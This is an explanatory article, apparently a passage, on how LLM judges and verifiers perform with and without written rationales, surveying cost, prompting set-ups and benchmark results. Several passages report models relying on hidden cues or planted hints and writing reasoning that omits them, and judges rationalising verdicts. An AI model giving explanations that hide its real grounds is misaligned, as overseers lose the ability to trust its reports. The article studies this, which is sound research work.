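# How removing the rationale affects the verdicts of AI judges and verifiers

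## What is taken away when a judge gives only a verdict?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. These models write answers, and they now also do much of the work of assessing them. A judge is a language model that does this assessment. It may pick the better of two replies, score a summary from 1 to 5, or flag a message as unsafe. A verifier is a judge that decides whether an answer, or one step of it, is correct. A critic is a judge that must point out faults as well as give a verdict. Any of them can write out its reasons, and that text is the rationale. A reasoned verdict comes after the model has written some reasoning. A bare verdict is a label, choice or score with no reasoning text before it.

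*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which Benjamin buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. One assistant answers $115 and another answers $295, and GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, has to choose between them. GPT-4's response begins with the verdict that the $295 answer is correct. It then calculates the three subtotals correctly as $100, $90 and $90, but adds them up to $295. When given the same question without the candidate answers, GPT-4 gets $280.

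Without the rationale, the judge's output in this case would have been the single letter B. The verdict would have been just as wrong, and readers couldn't have seen where the mistake lay. But the rationale didn't correct the verdict, because the judge ruled first and did the sums afterwards. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt, and 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading. The default prompt already asks for a short explanation before the verdict, so this very small test compares two kinds of reasoning and has no condition without reasons.

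Verdicts without a rationale are common. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) studies whether models admit that a planted hint changed their answer. To make the labelling scale, it uses a judge that must output exactly one of three labels (disclosure, fabricated or evasive). OpenAI lists classification as a common use of "none", the lowest reasoning setting for some of its models.

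Cost is the plainest motive. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the price of judging *N* answers as

*C* = *N* · (α*B*<sub>in</sub> + β*B*)

where *B*<sub>in</sub> is the length of the prompt, *B* is the token budget (the most the judge may write), and α and β are the prices of an input and an output token. Their one-word verdicts had a budget of 10 tokens and their reasoned verdicts 8,192. Over the 64,824 judgments in each of their configurations, that puts the ceiling on output at roughly 650,000 tokens in one case and 531 million in the other. The real saving is smaller than this ratio suggests, since a rationale can stop well short of its ceiling and the prompt costs the same either way. Delay also grows with the length of the output, because the tokens come one after another.

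A program can extract a verdict more easily from a one-word reply than from a page of argument. Laddha and colleagues apply six extraction rules to every reply, in order of priority, and keep a third outcome, "Undefined", for replies where no rule finds a verdict. A one-word reply also puts the verdict in a known place, which makes its probability easy to read off.

### Five ways of removing the rationale

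At least five different manipulations go by the name of removing the rationale, and they don't all take away the same thing.

One way to remove the rationale is to ask for no explanation, which changes only the wording of the prompt. The "Vanilla" judge in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, names the response it prefers without having to explain. The benchmark also includes the Arena-Hard judge, whose prompt has the model write its own reference answer and analyse both responses before giving a verdict. A gap between these two judges could come from the analysis, the independent solution or the rest of the prompt, and the comparison alone is not enough to determine which.

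Switching off thinking mode changes a setting, not the prompt. In thinking mode, a model writes a long reasoning trace, often hidden from the user, before it answers. With the mode off, a judge can still write a visible rationale if the prompt asks for one. A study that turns thinking off but keeps "explain, then decide" in the prompt therefore removes the reasoning trace but still asks for a rationale before the verdict.

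Capping the output is a cruder method, because it cuts the text at a fixed length, whatever the model was in the middle of writing. On a thinking model, the cap also covers the hidden reasoning. OpenAI warns that a response can hit the limit before any visible text appears, with the user still paying for the reasoning, and it recommends that developers starting out with its reasoning models reserve at least 25,000 tokens. In Laddha and colleagues' study, the models that always think spent a ten-token budget entirely on reasoning and never reached a verdict, so the comparison between budgets leaves them out. Because a cap alone may produce no verdict, the researchers also changed the prompt, telling the judge to answer in a single word and to look only at the final answer. For the Qwen3 models, which can run with or without thinking, the large budget also switched thinking mode on. The ten-token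 verdicts were often competitive on mathematics but did worse on general tasks. For Qwen3, these results can't be attributed to the cap alone, since the prompt and thinking mode changed with it.

An explanation that comes after the verdict can't influence it, because a language model generates text from left to right and each token can depend only on what comes before it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of whether judges' explanations reflect their actual grounds, uses a baseline in which the judge gives a verdict and then a brief explanation. This is a bare verdict by the definition above, though readers may mistake it for a reasoned one because the output includes reasons. The study's alternatives put the work first. One requires notes and scores on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before the verdict, and another makes the judge quote its evidence before scoring.

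The last manipulation, which is the easiest to miss, is hiding a rationale that the model still writes. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's recent models return an empty thinking field unless the developer asks for a summary. The model still writes the reasoning and uses it to reach the answer, and Anthropic still charges for every token of it. Hiding the rationale this way keeps it from the reader but doesn't affect the verdict.

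An instruction to answer in one word doesn't guarantee a bare verdict, because it governs only the visible reply and the model may first reason in a hidden trace. Users can't prevent this with many of the strongest current models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reject any request to disable thinking, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the setting "none". Smaller models give users more control. Claude Haiku 5.5 lets them disable thinking at all but its two highest effort levels, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a separate setting that turns off thinking before the answer.

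Newer Claude models use adaptive thinking and may skip the reasoning trace when a request looks simple. A set of one-word verdicts from such a model could therefore mix easy cases judged without reasoning and hard cases judged with it. The wording of the prompt won't show whether the model reasoned, but the response data can. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens used for each reply, and a thinking block in an Anthropic response shows that the model reasoned. If an experiment reports neither, readers can't tell which kind of verdict it measured.

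### The candidate's reasoning is something else

All five manipulations concern text that the judge writes. A researcher can also remove text that the judge reads, such as the reasoning the candidate model produced to reach its answer. The two are easy to confuse because both comparisons are labelled "with reasoning" and "without reasoning".

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, varied only what the judges were shown. The judges saw a question and an answer, with or without the candidate's reasoning, and replied only "certain" or "uncertain". On factual questions where fewer than a quarter of the candidate's answers were right, showing the reasoning to a small judge, Qwen3-8B, cut its accuracy from 58.2% to 33.2%, mostly because fluent but mistaken reasoning led it to accept wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger judge,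 was more accurate on the same questions with the reasoning. Because the judges gave bare verdicts in both conditions, the study provides evidence about what to show a judge but can't settle whether a judge should write its own reasons. Tu and colleagues list the lack of a condition with written reasons as a limitation.

### What the judge compares, and how to read its answer

The form of the question partly determines how much a judge has to work out before it can rule. A pointwise judge scores one answer alone, while a pairwise judge compares two. Pairwise judging can pick up differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, and the order in which the answers appear can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. Many set-ups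 also impose a forced choice, in which the judge must pick from a fixed list of verdicts that may or may not include "tie" or "unsure".

Reference-based judging puts the known correct answer in the prompt. In the bookstore problem, a judge given the answer $280 only has to see that $295 is different, while a judge without it has to do the sum. Removing the rationale probably hurts more when there is no reference, so results from one set-up don't automatically carry over to the other. Laddha and colleagues supply the reference, along with its worked solution where the dataset has one. Zheng and colleagues tried something in between, moving the reasoning into an earlier call. They had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then pasted its solution into the judging prompt as the reference, which reduced the failures to 3 in 20.

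The token in which the judge states its decision is the verdict token. Before producing it, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and ordinary use keeps the winner and throws the rest away. A token-based score keeps more. If the judge puts 0.7 on "B" and 0.3 on "A", the verdict is B with a score of 0.7. For ratings, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, weight each possible score *s*<sub>i</sub> by its probability:

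score = Σ *p*(*s*<sub>i</sub>) · *s*<sub>i</sub>

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates the benefit of averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. In its example, a judge rates two short stories, and 5 is the most likely score for both, so they tie. The weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first story wins. In most of the paper's tests, the average picked the better answer more often than the most likely score did. When a model's interface doesn't expose these probabilities, repeated sampling can estimate them. Liu and colleagues drew 20 ratings per item from GPT-4 for this reason.

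Verbalised confidence is a figure the model generates in its text, such as "90% sure". It can be read without access to token probabilities, but it adds to the text the model must generate, and it may not match the probability of the verdict token.

Calibration is how closely either kind of confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts at 80% confidence, about eight in ten are correct. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by squared error, so a judge that is 90% confident in a verdict scores 0.01 if the verdict is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Over many cases, a judge gets the lowest average score when its confidence equals its true chance of being right. Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same, for instance if a judge makes the same errors with more confidence.

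For judges that screen for something bad, such as unsafe text, two more figures matter: recall, the share of bad cases the judge catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Recall isn't enough by itself, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless for telling bad cases from harmless ones.

### Early history, 2023–2024

The first influential designs differed on whether the judge should explain its verdict. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, with prompts that asked for an explanation and then a verdict. They counted the explanations as one of the two main benefits of using a model as judge. G-Eval, from the same year, ended its prompt with a form marked "scores ONLY", and the judge wrote no reasons about the summary it was scoring. Liu and colleagues described G-Eval as using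 chain of thought, the usual term for step-by-step reasoning, but the steps were general instructions for evaluating. The model wrote them once from the task description, and the same instructions then went into the prompt for every item.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, compared the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT with human raters of summaries and dialogue, both with and without a written rationale. For the coherence of summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.344 when the prompt demanded only a score and 0.635 when it asked for an analysis first. The correlation also rose under two prompts that did not ask for analysis before the score. It reached 0.46 when the prompt left the form of the reply open, although the replies still mostly consisted of a single number. It reached 0.557 when the prompt asked for the score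 first and the explanation afterwards, although the score cannot depend on text that comes later. For the relevance of summaries, scoring first gave a higher correlation than analysing first, and overall Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better. They guess that a model asked to explain its rating tends to give ratings that are easier to explain. Part of the gain in this study therefore came from the wording of the prompt, not from reasoning the judge had done before scoring.

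The gain did not appear in every study. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) tested prompts for rating short fiction and found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on the ratings. ChatGPT was also one of the judges in this study, so the choice of model alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

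## Why would writing reasons change the verdict?

Chiang and Lee found that judges agreed with people more when the judges wrote an analysis first, while the study of short fiction found almost no effect. Both results could be right, because writing before ruling can affect a judge in several ways. It may help the judge work something out. It may also commit the judge to one of many possible arguments, introduce irrelevant criteria, or justify a verdict the model had already reached. More than one of these can be true at once, but they imply different results when someone removes, shortens or replaces the text.

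### Room for intermediate results

A language model computes each token in one forward pass, which takes the input once through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process but doesn't add layers. When a judge writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, so the next pass can start from it.

Suppose a coat costs $80, a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax, and a candidate model gives the final price as $68. To check this, a judge has to take 25% off $80 to get $60, add 10% to get $66, and compare $66 with $68. Each step needs the result of the one before. A judge that writes "$60" and then "$66" does the steps one at a time, while a judge that gives only a verdict has to do all three within the layers of a single forward pass. A large model can probably do three steps this way, but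 probably not thirty.

The check becomes easier if the candidate shows its working: "$80 less 25% is $60, and $60 plus 10% is $68." The judge can then check both steps at once, and one pass may be enough to spot that the second is wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models that grade each step of a solution in one pass. Such a model can check steps that follow easily from a few earlier ones. But if the candidate gives only its conclusion, any one-pass verifier able to check it could also have solved the problem. Removing the rationale should therefore hurt most when the check takes many steps and the candidate hasn't shown them.

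He and colleagues put the limit in mathematical form. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a computation of fixed depth can reach on it:

ceiling<sub>n</sub> = sup<sub>C</sub> Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)]

Here *x* is a random input of length *n*, *y*(*x*) is the right answer, and *C* ranges over circuits whose depth doesn't grow with *n*. The paper proves that if filler replaces the written reasoning of a transformer (the design behind most language models), accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, whatever the training. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task much like following a series of rotations and naming the final orientation out of 60. Models that wrote out each intermediate orientation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When filler replaced that text, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Among models trained to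 answer without writing anything, those with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110.

Ordinary language models show a similar decline. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with answers after written reasoning, and grouped arithmetic word problems by the number of steps in the solution. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B:

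| Steps | Questions | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The last row covers only 14 questions, but the drop from three steps to four is hard to attribute to chance. Kurtulush acknowledges that the design can't separate the benefit of writing things down from the benefit of more computation. But when He and colleagues gave larger Qwen3 models the rotation task in words, with filler of the same length as the original reasoning, the models scored close to guessing, so the number of tokens can't explain the gain by itself. In both studies the models were solving problems, not judging answers, so the results apply to judging only to the extent that the judge has to solve the problem itself.

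### One argument out of several

A judge usually samples one rationale out of the many it could have written. If *r* is a rationale, *x* the case and *v* the verdict, the overall probability of a reasoned verdict is

*p*(*v* | *x*) = Σ<sub>r</sub> *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*v* | *x*, *r*)

Suppose that, for a borderline message, seven in ten of the possible rationales end in "unsafe" and the rest in "safe". If the verdict token nearly always agrees with the rationale, the overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7. But in any single run, one label or the other has a probability close to 1 at the verdict token, so the uncertainty is visible only across runs. A bare verdict doesn't depend on a sampled rationale, so the probability of "unsafe" could be near 0.7 in a single run. This isn't guaranteed, because the bare verdict comes from a different computation.

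If this account is right, verdict tokens should have probabilities near 1 after almost any rationale, including one that leads to a wrong verdict. A judge's confidence should also rise as the reasoning goes on, and its spread of possible scores should narrow. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) checked the verdict tokens of three small Qwen3 models. They sampled 64 reasoned answers to each question in a multiple-choice test of common sense and in OpenAI's moderation dataset, where the model labels a message safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.99. But the models got only 67% to 82% of the test questions right.

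### Criteria that don't belong

A judge asked which of two summaries is more accurate may start writing about tone, perhaps because tone is easy to write about, and then build on those remarks in later sentences. If this happens, reasoning should help less, or do harm, when distracting material is present or the right basis for the decision is hard to put into words.

The evidence on distraction is mixed. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) tested two models with thinking mode on and off while adding different kinds of information to the prompt. With no added information, thinking raised accuracy by 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for a Hunyuan model. With two pieces of misleading information, Qwen's gain shrank to 2 or 3 points and Hunyuan did worse with thinking than without. Irrelevant information, which is closer to the worry about stray criteria, left Qwen's gain at around 9 points.

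Models have trouble dropping a stray line of thought once it is in their reasoning, though. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted reasoning about a different question at the start of a model's reasoning, then let the model continue. The larger models could nearly always tell that such text was about a different question when asked directly, but they mostly continued it when it appeared in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 failures from a model with 70 billion parameters, and in 28 of them the model continued in the style of the inserted text. Because the researchers supplied the distraction, the experiment shows how a stray criterion can persist, but not how often a judge introduces one itself. A direct test would give judges pairs of answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, such as length,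 and compare their verdicts with and without written reasoning.

### Reasons for a verdict already reached

The rationale may also have no effect on the verdict, even when the model writes it first. The model may favour a verdict as soon as it has processed the question and then write a rationale to fit it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites earlier work in which models relied on a hidden cue to answer and then wrote reasoning that didn't mention the cue. If this is all that happens, replacing the rationale should not change the verdict, and verdicts given with and without a rationale should agree.

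Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much of a cue's influence passes through the text. They added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and looked at reasoning that never mentioned the professor. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*<sub>h</sub> the question with the hint, *c* and *c*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning that the model writes for each, and *p*<sub>h</sub> the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

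direct effect = E[*p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*<sub>h</sub>, *c*) − *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*)]

indirect effect = E[*p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*<sub>h</sub>(*x*, *c*)]

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the written reasoning did affect the answer. The direct effect was often about as large, and it was generally larger when the hint was in metadata that gave away the answer. A cue therefore influences the answer partly through the reasoning and partly directly, in proportions that depend on the model and the cue.

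Writing reasons can change a model's answers even when its accuracy stays the same. Kurtulush found that Qwen-2.5-7B scored 90.5% on a set of school science questions both with and without written reasons, but writing them had corrected 39 answers and made 39 others wrong.

### The reasoning swap

In January 2026, Yaldiz and colleagues reported an experiment that bears on both the lost doubt and the idle text. They took cases in which a model had reasoned its way to a label and given it a probability close to 1. They then deleted that reasoning and put in reasoning from a different item in the same dataset, picked at random from those where the model had reached the opposite label. So a message that the model had called safe might now come with an argument that some other message was unsafe. The model then produced its verdict again, with the new text in place of its own. These are the shares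 of verdicts that flipped to the label of the borrowed reasoning:

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 92.15% | 96.88% | 99.42% |
| Moderation | 100.00% | 92.36% | 96.85% |

The token for the new verdict still had a probability extremely close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the model produces this token by extracting the conclusion from the text, without assessing whether it is correct. The token's probability would then measure how clearly the text indicates a label rather than how likely that label is to be right.

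The swap rules out the strong version of the rationalisation explanation, in which the model settles on a verdict at the start and keeps it whatever the text contains. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which the model leans towards a verdict, writes reasons that fit it, and then bases its final verdict on those reasons. The swap would flip that verdict too, because it replaces the reasons after the initial leaning has shaped them.

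Independent evidence supports the extraction reading. He et al. cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems to its first 25%, 50% or 75% and forced an answer. Accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%, and the kept text already contained the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of problems, so the model was right about as often as it had an answer to copy. Across the models and benchmarks they tested, shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, which suggests that the final step depends more on a sentence stating the answer than on the order of the argument. We would expect this on hard problems, because the pass that produces the verdict has a fixed depth and cannot redo a long argument.

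But extraction can't fully explain the verdicts. Pure copying would have flipped all of them, and in one setting nearly 8% stayed the same. The direct effect in Zaman and Srivastava's study also shows that the question can change the answer even when the reasoning stays the same. Yaldiz and colleagues assume that conflicting text makes the model less certain internally, but they don't measure that separately. They also swapped whole traces, so their result can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of a closing line that names the label. Changing only that line would help to distinguish the two.

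The models were also small and all from one family. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that larger models have the same problem, since theirs had up to 70 billion parameters and were free to reject the planted text. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after flawed planted reasoning helped, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, whether the verdict is right therefore depends on the rationale, and generating the verdict token provides little further check.

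### Which tasks gain from reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,218 comparisons of direct answers and written reasoning from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The researchers' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same split. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the reply. These findings fit the idea that writing helps by storing intermediate results. Results varied across the few judging tasks in the collection, with large gains on one dialogue-evaluation dataset and none on essay scoring.

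*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six tasks where deliberation makes people do worse. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters built by hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's barely changed. Reasoning also hurt performance at recognising faces and at learning labels with exceptions. On the other three tasks it helped or made little difference, so the effect of deliberation on people is only a rough guide to when reasoning will hurt models.

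Work from 2025 and 2026 does not overturn the large gains in mathematics, but it complicates the rest, most clearly for factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that thinking raised GPT-5's score on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%, where the 2024 results gave reason to expect very little gain. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8, but its rate of hallucinated answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. The benefit of thinking for a judge of facts may therefore depend heavily on the model.

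Difficulty also seems to matter within a single kind of task. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of sentiment labelling, models did worse with thinking than without it in 14% of comparisons when the labels were fine-grained emotions, and in 36% to 57% when they were simpler. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people answered a survey. Thinking changed accuracy by at most 2 points and took 3 to 21 times as long. Thinking may not help where a model already does well. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on the characters in a string, Gemma4-31B scored almost the same with thinking on or off, and Qwen3.6-27B did better with it off when the prompt included one example.

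Claims that reasoning lowers accuracy need more care. Kurtulush had predicted a drop on MMLU and on the school science questions, but found changes between zero and a gain of 4.6 points. Scores on the science questions were already between 82% and 95% without reasoning, which left little room for a gain. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) do report harm in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, on questions about what characters in a story believe. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.705 to 0.648 with reasoning on. On a harder one, DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which the researchers take as a sign that long thinking collapses. But they also limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly the same length in English. Some of the errors may therefore be responses cut off before they reached an answer. The limit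 can't explain all the harm unless it also cut off the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which scored lower on the harder benchmark at high reasoning effort (0.693) than at low (0.838).

Judging can involve anything from arithmetic to reading a character's intentions, so an average over mixed cases is a poor guide to any one kind of work. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), the thinking judge alone was right on 16.58% of the reasoning items, and the non-thinking judge alone on 1.72%. On ordinary chat items, both were right 93.43% of the time.

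## How much accuracy is lost when an answer has to be checked?

Some questions have a definite answer, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a sum comes to $280. Here researchers can count a judge's wrong verdicts with and without reasoning, and they don't have to decide whose taste the judge should match.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tests small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat pairs in which the worse answer can be fluent or nearly on target, safety, and reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. Each model judged the pairs in both orders, using the same prompts with thinking mode on and off. Averaged over the four categories, thinking raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points at every size.

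The researchers also tried to improve the judges without thinking. They added solved examples to the prompt, or a rubric (a list of criteria), or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they tried taking a vote among several verdicts. These are the results for the largest model, with accuracy in per cent and computation relative to the plain judge:

| Set-up | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
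|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Vote | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Voting barely helped, probably because a judge that misreads a pair once tends to misread it again. Seven examples raised the average by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from thinking, and took more than four times the computation. The reference answer gave the largest average gain of the four, 6.2 points, although the last column leaves out the work Claude did to write it.

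Safety is the exception, where the rubric beat thinking by almost 8 points. The researchers attribute this to safety being a matter of policy, which a rubric can spell out. But they wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the one for dangerous requests defines refusal as the correct behaviour. A judge with that rubric only has to find the refusal, so the result is weak evidence for what a general safety rubric could do. The rubric also lowered the smallest model's safety accuracy, from 47.8% to 44.0%. With or without thinking, that model scored below the 50% expected from guessing on both safety and hard chat.

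Much of the gain on reasoning seems to come from judges being less influenced by the order of the answers. Without thinking, the largest model changed its pick on 23.6% of reasoning pairs when the answers were swapped. It was right in one order and wrong in the other, so each of these pairs counts as half an error, and together they account for about 12 of its 23 points of error. With thinking, it changed its pick on only 3.6% of pairs, and that drop accounts for about 10 of the 19 points it gained. The calculation is rough because the researchers tested for bias on a sample of 1,000 items.

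They tested for other biases by adding a line to the prompt saying that 90% of people preferred one answer, that a well-known system or a human expert had written it, that its author belonged to some demographic group, or that its author volunteered at an animal shelter. In a further test, another model padded the worse answer. Across all six tests, including the one for order, 85.3% of verdicts stayed the same without thinking and 91.1% with it. Padding changed the most verdicts in both modes, leaving 73.9% the same without thinking and 83.5% with it. But on hard chat, the thinking judge was slightly less consistent when the prompt named the answer's source. These figures also measure consistency, so a wrong verdict that stays the same counts as a success.

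The pattern held outside English. On a sample of a multilingual version of RewardBench, thinking raised the largest model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%, with gains in all 23 language versions. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 20 points, while accuracy on ordinary chat didn't change.

The researchers say that thinking less than doubles the computation. That is true of the largest model's average, but not of its reasoning cases (2.45 times), and only if the prompt is counted. For ordinary chat, they estimate 4.5 trillion operations to read the prompt in either mode, plus 0.8 trillion to write the reply without thinking or 3.4 trillion with it. Thinking therefore raises the total by about half but roughly quadruples the computation used for writing. The second increase matters more to anyone who has to wait for the reply or who pays more for output tokens than for input tokens.

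The same estimates suggest that even without thinking, the judge wrote more than a verdict. For the largest model, writing took 18% to 30% as much computation as reading a prompt that contained a question and two answers. A label alone would need a tiny fraction of that. The 10-point gap therefore probably reflects the advantage of a long reasoning trace over a short visible reply, and a judge that gave only a verdict might have done even worse.

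### The same models on three benchmarks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also compare thinking with a short reply, and their prompts make this explicit. The judge without thinking has to give "a short explanation" before its verdict, and the thinking judge "an explanation". They ran Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in both modes on RewardBench, on its successor RewardBench 2, and on JudgeBench, whose pairs come from difficult questions in mathematics, code, reasoning and college-level knowledge. Overall accuracy was as follows:

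| Model | Without thinking | With thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.04% | 78.35% | 8.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.96% | 86.50% | 4.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.20% | 87.86% | 5.66 |

Thinking used about 19 times as many tokens with the smallest model and about 6 times as many with the other two. Zhang and colleagues count only the tokens a judge generates, not the prompt, so these figures don't contradict the earlier "less than double". For the 4-billion-parameter model, the earlier study's estimates for generating the output alone rise 3.6 to 7.3 times, which agrees well.

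Thinking raised accuracy most in mathematics and code. In safety and knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. The three benchmarks mix these subjects in very different proportions. Mathematics and code make up almost half of RewardBench but only about a tenth of RewardBench 2, which has no coding category. Half of JudgeBench is knowledge questions. Zhang and colleagues use the uneven gains to train a router that decides case by case whether the judge should think.

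Two of their worked cases show what the difference looks like. The first, from mathematics, turned on how many times 7 divides 50 factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second 7, so the count is

⌊50/7⌋ + ⌊50/49⌋ = 7 + 1 = 8

One of the two answers missed the extra 7. Without thinking, the judge preferred that answer because its explanations were more detailed. With thinking, it did the calculation, found the mistake and chose the other answer.

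The second case is a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. The judge with thinking reached the wrong verdict because it took the option about a 128 Hz fork to be correct and marked down the answer that had chosen differently. Without thinking, it reached the right verdict for a poor reason. It treated three of the options as correct and favored the answer that looked more like a single choice. Cases like this make it hard to say that thinking damaged a sound judgment, because the judge's medical reasoning was flawed in both modes.

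Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The gap was much larger, at 12.6 points (67.3% against 79.9%). But the two models were trained differently, so not all of the gap can be attributed to reasoning before the verdict.

### When the judge lacks the knowledge

Law is a good test of the difference between knowing and working out, since a legal question can have a definite answer that no amount of thinking will produce without the statute. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, which range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Human annotators confirmed which answer in each pair was better. The researchers then ran five judges with thinking on and off, and gave some of the thinking judges a reference answer as well:

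| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.18% | 86.85% | 91.81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.34% | 82.95% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.97% | 77.84% | 86.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.60% | 75.69% | 82.26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.14% | 74.87% | – |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but the gains are very small, and one of the five judges did worse with it. One point of accuracy is about 13 pairs, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Giving the same judges the reference answer raised their accuracy by 5 to 8 points, which suggests that they mostly lacked knowledge of the law.

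The candidates' answers may also have made judging easier. For every kind of task except drafting, the researchers had the candidates write an analysis before the final answer, which gave the judge reasoning to check. The strongest judges may also have little room to improve. Two people who independently judged a sample of the pairs agreed on 79.2% of them with ties allowed and 83.9% without, so some of these judges' apparent errors could be on pairs where lawyers would disagree.

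Accuracy changed more in some categories than on average. Thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 4.4 points on analysing facts and evidence but lowered it by 3.6 points on legal drafting, which has only 124 pairs.

### Competition proofs

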